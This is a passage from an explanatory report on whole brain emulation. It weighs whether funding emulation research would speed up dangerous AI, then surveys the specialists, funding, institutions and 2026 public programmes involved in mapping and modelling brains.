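Δ matters just as much. The author gets 0.3 months by guessing that everything the field does before AGI would shorten the later work by one or two months, then crediting $100 million with a share of that saving proportional to its share of the field's spending. He thinks the saving would be small because most of the delay would come from working out the learning rules. Almost nobody studies these at the necessary scale now, and he doubts anyone could work them out without very advanced AI. If early research did find some of the rules and $100 million saved three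 months, the answer would be ten times as high. Combined with the supporter's other figures, it would be 150 times the author's estimate.

The formula also simplifies by assuming a constant risk of collapse. A treaty might instead run for a fixed two years, and then nine days would matter only if the emulations were due within nine days of its expiry. The formula is mainly useful for showing that the dispute is about how much early research would save and whether emulations would be useful, not about the exact length of a pause.

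### Could partial success do harm?

A project that fails to emulate a human brain may still reveal a lot about how brains work. 80,000 Hours worries that developers would use this knowledge to build neuromorphic AI. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI less safe than other forms of AI because it would have the brain's messiness but not necessarily its compassion, which is also the reason behind Eth's J-shaped curve.

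*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the whole field mainly because partial progress could help AI companies. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very good for humanity, since it would amount to an AGI with roughly human values. But he expects researchers to master the brain piece by piece, and a project that had solved half the problem would have produced methods those companies could use, without the human values that justified the project. On this view, the research does harm at every stage until it almost completely succeeds, which it probably won't do.

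He considers several ways around the problem:

- **Filling gaps with machine learning.** Modellers could train the parts they can't measure. He replies that it is much easier to train a part to be useful than to train it to be human. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then drift, as its artificial learning rules took it somewhere else.
- **Leaving out learning.** A frozen-weight emulation wouldn't reveal how the brain learns. But he thinks a mind that is accurate for a minute would be about as useful as a language model, and developers already have those.
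- **Working in secret.** A single closed project could keep its partial results to itself. He doubts that anyone could keep such a large project closed for so many years.
- **Copying without understanding.** A team could scan and run a brain without studying it. In practice, he argues, it would need partial models to test its methods, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one.

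He also notes that some people are deliberately looking for the dangerous part. He reports that a company called Flourish has raised $500 million and that one of its neuroscientists talks of discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

A commenter who agrees with most of the essay makes an exception for connectomics. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that thousands of small studies have already measured most of what a connectome could reveal about it. A whole-brain map would therefore add little danger by exposing that algorithm, but it would speed up work on innate drives. He says laboratories now characterise about ten of the few thousand groups of neurons behind these drives each year, so the work would take centuries at that rate.

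The essay's author replies that his argument wasn't mainly about projects that only map wiring, but he remains suspicious. AI safety researchers have often accepted a small speed-up of AI in exchange for progress on safety, and he thinks the results were bad. He compares a funder to someone in a used-car lot who can't tell good cars from bad ones and should shop elsewhere. He mainly wants to delay AGI, while the commenter thinks AGI will come anyway and is willing to risk a slight speed-up to learn how to make it safe.

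### Would the research speed up AI?

The memo estimates the speed-up by first estimating how much of AI's progress comes from neuroscience. An appendix sorts 20 major advances in machine learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Only two owed it a lot, the original idea of a neural network and an early design for recognising images, and both date from before 1990. For future progress, the memo puts the share at 3%. It also estimates that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

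This is reassuring about $100 million spent on ordinary neuroscience, but it doesn't answer the essay's argument. The essay accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but argues that this is because neuroscientists haven't yet understood enough of the brain to be worth copying, and that a project close to emulating one would have. An average over past research is weak evidence about what would happen at that stage.

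The memo allows for a single large discovery. If neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of producing an insight that brings AI forward by five years, the expected gain is one year per decade, or 10% instead of 3%. That raises the estimated effect of $100 million to two or three days. But an average of two or three days might mean that almost all such grants have no effect and one in several hundred brings AI forward by years.

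If $100 million is too little to produce dangerous partial results, it is probably also too little to bring a human emulation much closer, so it is hard for a donor to argue that the research is both safe and valuable. Supporters can avoid this problem by choosing projects that help with safety before any emulation exists, as the commenter does.

### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence*, and 80,000 Hours repeats, that humanity would go through two dangerous transitions if people emulated a human brain before building another kind of AGI. The brain's design probably limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, so developers would sooner or later build something more powerful. If the more powerful AI came first and went well, it could help people manage the arrival of emulations, so there would be only one dangerous transition.

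Developing emulation first is still safer if it reduces the risk of the second transition, to AGI, by enough to offset the risk of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the arrival of emulations has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that emulated researchers would cut the risk from the later AGI by a quarter.

| Risk if AGI comes first | Risk from AGI after emulation | Total risk if emulation comes first |
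|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 19% |
| 80% | 60% | 62% |

Pursuing emulation doubles the estimated risk of catastrophe for someone who thinks AGI is fairly safe, barely changes it for someone who puts the risk at 20%, and greatly reduces it for someone who thinks catastrophe is otherwise likely. This is why 80,000 Hours makes pessimism about other AI one of its conditions for pursuing emulation.

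Eth thinks the first transition would be mild and the second much safer, for the reasons given in the previous section. But he wants to speed up emulation only in ways that don't also make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

### Does the order of discoveries matter?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers make the necessary advances. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers were slower. If scanning and modelling were ready long before computers were fast enough, the first emulations would be few and slow, and society could adjust. If computers were ready first, a company that solved the last biological problem could start a huge number at once.

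Computing has since had more than a decade to outpace the biology. By the memo's figures, the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 emulations by the end of 2026 and 5,000 by the end of 2027, if they did nothing else. Each further year of delay makes it more likely that emulations will arrive suddenly. This is a reason to speed up the biology, but only for someone who expects human emulation to happen eventually.

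Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. The worry about neuromorphic AI also favours scanning first, since developers who don't understand the brain can't use its methods to build AI. The essay's author would reply that nobody can get a scanned brain to run without learning a great deal about how it works.

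Eckersley and Sandberg also think a lot depends on computer security. If thieves can easily take over other people's computers, emulations could destabilise relations between countries. If owners can keep control of their machines, emulation is comparatively safe, and sharing the research openly makes it safer. They tentatively expect that owners can keep control, so they recommend open science and free software. For anyone who fears partial results, that is the wrong policy, because AI companies could read everything the project learned.

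Eth proposes speeding up the development of nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that don't yet exist. They would sit inside a living brain and record electrical and chemical activity in large circuits, down to the level of single synapses. He thinks an emulation probably needs them, because a scan of dead tissue can't show the processing that happens inside cells. A neuromorphic AI only needs some of the brain's general principles, and its designers can invent the rest. The probes should therefore help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI.

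They would help both emulation and neuromorphic AI overtake AI built from scratch, but Eth argues that this need not make neuromorphic AI more likely overall. Emulation and neuromorphic AI depend on similar research and would probably arrive close together, so a few years could decide which came first. AI built from scratch is likely to arrive much earlier or much later than either, so the same few years would seldom change its place in the order.

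The argument is sensible, but it was more relevant in 2017. If Kokotajlo is roughly right, AI built from scratch will arrive decades before emulation or neuromorphic AI, so it hardly matters which of those two would have come first. Probes would also show neuroscientists how circuits learn, which is what the designers of neuromorphic AI want to know. Most of the progress towards emulation since 2017 has come from mapping dead tissue and recording with microscopes, without nanoscale probes.

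### The case for funding it anyway

The memo's author, relying partly on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation and that its funding is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. In such a small field, the first grants should do the most good. He calculates that $10 million would reduce risk five times as much per dollar as $100 million, and 30 times as much as $1 billion. He thinks $10 million might be worth investing. A billion would be hard to spend well, because hiring people and building laboratories takes years.

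His calculation covers only the risk from the first AGI and what follows soon after. It leaves out the benefits to medical research, which could use models of mice, or even of single circuits, long before anyone emulates a human. Someone who funds brain mapping for its medical value doesn't need a view on AI timelines, but would still have to consider whether the work might speed up dangerous AI.

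The case for emulation is stronger if AI timelines are long. In the model of the moratorium, emulation follows AGI. The possibility that emulation comes first is left out, but it is worth taking seriously if AGI might not arrive until the middle of the century or later. A donor who is unsure about timelines could reasonably spend a little on emulation as insurance, accepting that the money will achieve nothing if AGI arrives in 2030.

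An enforced pause that began soon and lasted decades would change the calculation most. With no superintelligent AI to help, building an emulation might take 20 years, or 240 months. But $100 million would also achieve more, because it is several years' worth of the field's present funding. If it brought emulation forward by two years, the formula would give 24/(2.718 × 240), or nearly 4%, compared with 0.9% in the memo's best case. The result depends only on the ratio of Δ to T, which is four times as high here. However, the 4% is a best case for a moratorium expected to last 20 years, and the memo gives only a 10% chance that politics would permit a moratorium of any length.

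Some people hope that a concentrated project could finish much sooner than is usually forecast. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a discussion of one such proposal with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The organiser thought the plan would be "huge if true", but few people had heard of it. One of the first topics was whether barcoding neurons would delay the plan.

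Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that a race to emulation might be worth supporting in some circumstances. If Flourish or another company had already discovered the brain's learning algorithms but had not yet turned them into a dangerous AI, an emulation project would reveal little new that was dangerous, and it might be worth trying to finish the emulation first.

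## Which disciplines and institutions does the work need?

Emulating a brain takes at least eight kinds of specialist, from physiologists who record the living animal to lawyers who work out how people may use the emulation. Most of them work in separate laboratories that choose their own projects, so the project also needs institutions that can get them to plan around the same animal. Attempts to do this have had mixed results so far.

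### One mouse, from living animal to running model

Nobody has completed the whole process for a mouse, but published plans share most of their steps. The table lists which group does each step, and what can go wrong if it makes decisions without consulting the group responsible for the next step.

| Specialists | What they hand over | A likely mistake if they decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Physiologists | Recordings of the living brain | They record normal activity only, which fits several different models |
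| Chemists | Preserved, stained tissue | They leave out the protein labels that modellers need |
| Microscope engineers | Images | They gain speed by blurring the thinnest axons |
| Machine-learning researchers | A wiring map | They trace shapes well but don't identify cell types |
| Computational neuroscientists | Equations with fitted values | They choose neurons too detailed for any available computer |
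| High-performance computing specialists | A program that runs at a useful speed | They delete weak synapses that turn out to matter |
| Biomechanics and robotics researchers | A virtual body | They train controllers so capable that the brain hardly matters |
| Philosophers, ethicists and lawyers | Rules for consent, testing and treatment | They write rules that no laboratory can check |

Missing protein labels have limited the field's best data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that datasets with wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and that their wiring maps often lack molecular labels. According to Schons, MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, cost $100 million, most of it spent on the wiring. A modeller who wants to know which receptors a synapse had cannot go back and check the tissue, because it has been stained with heavy metal and cut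 into thin slices. Researchers have to add barcodes even earlier, while the animal is alive, so those who trace neurons must tell the physiologists what they need before recording begins.

Schons's plan for a mouse dataset depends on this kind of coordination. Physiologists would record two blocks of about a cubic millimetre in each mouse, for ten hours, at 200 or more readings a second. One block would come from a fixed list of regions, so modellers could compare mice, and the other from somewhere new. Chemists and microscopists would then map the same blocks with protein labels, and modellers would train a program to predict activity from structure. After 10, 25 and 50 mice, the team would revise what it measures. Voltage imaging cannot yet produce ten-hour recordings.

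Data engineers also make choices that affect everyone who later uses the data. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Software would therefore have to compress the images as the microscopes produced them, and its designers would decide what to discard before any modeller saw it.

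The work may need lawyers sooner than the state of the science would suggest. An early version of Eon Systems' website, *Upload the Human*, described a plan to upload terminally ill patients and early adopters in the company's second year, for $7 million each. If a patient were still alive when the chemical procedure began, a court would have to decide whether it was medicine, assisted dying or homicide. Someone would also have to decide who controlled the resulting files. A later version of the site, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, lists thirteen staff, none with a job title in law or ethics, though Eon's advisers include Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of emulation. Carboncopies has a framework covering researchers' responsibilities, informed consent and fair access.

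### How many people, and how much money?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 if people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. They acknowledge that these numbers are hard to determine.

The best-known projects are small by the standards of large-scale science. Schons counts about 125 contributors to OpenWorm after a decade and about 300 members of the FlyWire consortium. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* credits MICrONS to more than 150 scientists over more than seven years. The James Webb Space Telescope, by comparison, involved over 10,000 people and cost around $10 billion. These headcounts are a poor measure of effort, since someone who helped for a month counts the same as someone who stayed for years.

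Funding is harder to estimate, because work useful for emulation is mixed in with other neuroscience. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, excluding medical research. That may be low, since one American programme had $680 million in 2023, though some of its work is medical.

Schons's budget of about $100 million for a faithful model of an insect-sized brain includes $25 million to record 50 brains, $50 million to map them, and $10 million for a virtual body and some experiments on neuromodulation. But he gives no figure for further work on neuromodulation or on how connections grow and disappear, because he cannot guess the cost. Both are among his requirements for a faithful emulation, so $100 million is better read as a minimum.

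### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded the two largest attempts to model a mammal's brain in detail.

The Swiss government funded the Blue Brain Project from 2005 to the end of 2024. The project's *Press Resources* lists more than 350 employees over its lifetime, more than 280 papers and preprints, and 70 million modelled neurons, about as many as a mouse has. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as overcoming most of the obstacles to reconstructing mouse brains semi-automatically. The project's algorithms fill each brain region with cells at realistic densities instead of copying one animal's wiring, so Blue Brain left other researchers a large collection of software and data but not an emulation.

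The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, had a broader official aim. In 2012 the project said it should lay the technical foundation for computer-based brain research and bring together knowledge from different disciplines. Markram went further and said the project could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

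The Human Brain Project expected €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries. Divided evenly over ten years, the money comes to about €390,000 a year for each institution, enough for a few salaries. Laboratories also had to compete for grants in each of four phases, which gave them a reason to protect their own work.

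In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the Human Brain Project's executive committee cut much of its cognitive neuroscience research, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists said in an open letter to the European Commission that the project was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. An independent committee recommended clearer goals and the return of cognitive and systems neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger board. Markram said that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

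The cut was a mistake of the kind listed in the table. Cognitive neuroscientists study what people do with their brains, so they could have supplied behavioural data to check a simulation against.

The project produced an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a 5-million-neuron model of part of the hippocampus, but it never simulated a whole human brain. It also started a trial with 356 people in French hospitals to find out whether personalised brain models improve epilepsy surgery. Katrin Amunts, its scientific director from 2016, says in Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project* that it produced 160 free digital tools. Many of these are now part of EBRAINS, a research platform that continued after the project ended.

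Verdicts on the project differ sharply. The European Commission (2024) published an assessment by outside experts, and EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* quotes the assessment's conclusion that the project had a "transformative impact" on several fields. EBRAINS has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it didn't write the assessment. Critics told Scientific American that the results were fragmented and that the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. Even Viktor Jirsa, a member of the project's board, said in 2023 that the robotics work had "zero link" to the more clinical work.

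The two verdicts are compatible, because the experts mostly praised individual tools and results, while the critics wanted them to work together as a whole. The critics' complaint matters more for emulation. A good atlas is useful on its own, but an emulation fails if any of its main parts is missing or doesn't fit the others.

### FlyWire and focused research organisations

FlyWire organised its work very differently. Davi Bock's laboratory at Janelia had taken 21 million images of one fly's brain, and people in many laboratories proofread a shared online map made from them. Schons puts the proofreading at about 33 person-years, or about six weeks each if 300 people had shared it equally.

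This worked because the job divides easily. One person can correct a neuron without waiting for anyone else, and laboratories can use the corrected neuron straight away. But Wellcome estimates that a mouse would take 100,000 person-years, which would occupy the same 300 people for more than 300 years. The arrangement also couldn't supply what the original experiment lacked, such as recordings of that fly's brain activity.

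Designing a new mapping method is harder to divide, because a change to the stain affects both the microscope and the software. Focused research organisations are meant for problems like this. They employ 10 to 30 people for about five years to reach a technical milestone fixed in advance. The non-profit Convergent Research promotes these organisations, and E11 Bio was one of the first. E11 Bio's staff include specialists in genetic barcodes, expansion microscopy and image segmentation, who developed the PRISM mapping method together.

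In December 2024 Payne set a target of roughly tenfold growth each year in the volume mapped and the number of barcodes, which he said would lead to a mouse connectome within five years. PRISM's pilot covered about 0.01 mm³, so five tenfold increases would give 1,000 mm³, about twice the volume of a mouse brain. The plan is extremely ambitious, but anyone can check each year whether E11 Bio is meeting the target, which wasn't possible with the Human Brain Project's aim of understanding the brain.

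E11 Bio's milestone covers only the wiring. Payne thinks that labels for ion channels and cell types will be critical for realistic simulations, and PRISM can include some of them, but other institutions would have to record the animals and build the models. Schons would put all of this work in one place, which he calls a "brain fab". It would borrow automation from chip factories and medical laboratories, and handovers would be easier because everyone would work for the same organisation. However, a large facility could commit to particular methods before anyone knew which details an emulation needs. Starting with a fly or a fish would reduce that risk.

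Companies can also combine the disciplines. Eon says it has scanned 1.81 mm³ of mouse brain and now scans a cubic millimetre a month. At that rate a 500 mm³ brain would take about 42 years, so Eon would have to scan roughly 20 times as fast to finish within the two years it plans for a mouse. Outsiders need to check a company's publicity. Eon says on its site that its virtual fly has "No hand-coded behaviors", but its staff set the links between brain and body by hand.

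### Agreeing on standards

Specialists can only combine their results if they mean the same things by the same words. Schons gives "whole brain recording" as an example of a term that different authors use differently. Names for cell types can also differ, because one laboratory may sort neurons by shape and another by active genes. To give each neuron in a map the right electrical properties, a modeller has to know which names refer to the same cell type. *Brain Cell Atlas*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, proposes continued funding for work towards agreed names and data standards.

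Specialists who measure structure and activity in the same animal also have to agree on their methods in advance. Physiologists have to record each neuron's position, and chemists have to preserve landmarks such as blood vessels, so that microscopists can find the same neurons after the tissue has swollen or shrunk.

Shared file formats help people reuse the results. Two of the main ones are BIDS, mostly for brain scans, and NWB, for recordings of neurons. According to NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative*, the programme has funded eight archives, each for particular kinds of data, and together they hold nearly 14 petabytes. Raw images of one mouse brain at 10 nm would take up about 70 times as much space, so the archives couldn't simply accept them.

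The International Brain Laboratory, a group of 22 laboratories in Europe and the United States, shows what laboratories can achieve with a shared standard. Ta Nea's *Ανατροπή στη νευροεπιστήμη* (2026) describes how its members trained mice to turn a small wheel that moved a circle to the centre of a screen. Twelve laboratories recorded the mice's brain activity with the same protocol, and three at Princeton helped set common rules for quality and analysis. Their pooled data covered more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain regions and showed activity related to decisions across the whole brain. But the recordings came from 139 mice, or about 4,500 neurons per mouse, so they describe a typical mouse and couldn't be used to fit a copy of a particular one.

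Designing agreed tests of emulations takes the same mix of people. Physiologists know how much an animal's responses vary from day to day, machine-learning researchers know how to keep test data away from the modellers, and roboticists can tell when behaviour comes from the body's mechanics rather than the emulated brain.

### Public programmes in 2026

The BRAIN Initiative, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), pays for much of the American work on brain mapping, as well as a lot of other neuroscience. Its budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that it received $429 million for fiscal 2026. Of that, $195 million came from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, whose funding ends after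 that year. The remaining $234 million is about a third of the 2023 peak. In the letter The Transmitter covered, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for fiscal 2027.

BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million mapping programme that began in 2023, is the part of the BRAIN Initiative closest to emulation. It is expected to run for ten years (NJIT, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*). For 2024, NIH awarded $3.3 million to the programme's Harvard-led mouse centre (NIH, *BRAIN CONNECTS*, 2024) and $5.6 million to the Allen Institute's centre. A further call for better mapping technology opened in May 2026, with expected funding of $10 million (NIH, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, 2026). The programme aims to map synapses in mice, but in humans and other primates it maps the fibres that connect brain regions (NINDS, *NIH BRAIN Initiative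 launches projects*), and it doesn't aim to emulate people.

NIH also wants more teamwork, and on 31 August 2026 it announced grants of around $1 million a year for teams of three to six investigators. It expects the winners to help identify common standards (NIH, 2026). But The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that applicants had only 38 days to apply. That favours people who already work together over new collaborations between fields such as chemistry and robotics.

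In September the National Science Foundation, another US agency, announced a five-year, $19 million imaging observatory led by Bock, now at the University of Vermont, with the University of California San Diego. The observatory's pilot projects include single-celled organisms and the eyes of sharks and other animals, according to NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026). In The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock says he wants to bring the technology to all areas of biology. The observatory may help emulation mainly by training more people to use the technology.

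### Where a newcomer could start

Schons says some useful projects would cost only about $100,000, and that a newcomer might be the only person working on a given idea. The best starting point depends on the person's training:

- A physiologist could stimulate neurons in fish or flies, record how the others respond, and pass the same animals on for mapping.
- A chemist could look for labels that mark receptors and ion channels and still work after tissue has expanded 16-fold.
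- An optical engineer could work on lenses that are both fast and sharp, or on cheaper equipment. One group has already matched the speed of new electron microscopes with refurbished ones at a tenth of the price.
- A machine-learning researcher could improve tracing on the neurons where software fails most often. Schons estimates that proofreading 1,000 difficult mouse neurons as training examples would cost about $2.5 million.
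- A computational neuroscientist could take a complete dataset from a small animal, remove one kind of measurement at a time, and see how much worse the model gets. That would show which measurements a mouse project should pay for.
- A computing specialist could write software that compresses images as they arrive, or event-driven programs that run well on thousands of chips.
- A roboticist could build a mouse body that takes its commands from the nerves that control real muscles. As of October 2025, according to Schons, nobody had connected a rodent brain model to a simulated body.
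- A philosopher or ethicist could work with modellers on which signs of distress to look for in an emulated animal, and a lawyer could draft consent terms for human donors.

Someone without a laboratory could check the field's calculations. Zanichelli and colleagues have published 24 datasets and a cost calculator, and anyone can inspect the calculator's assumptions and propose changes.
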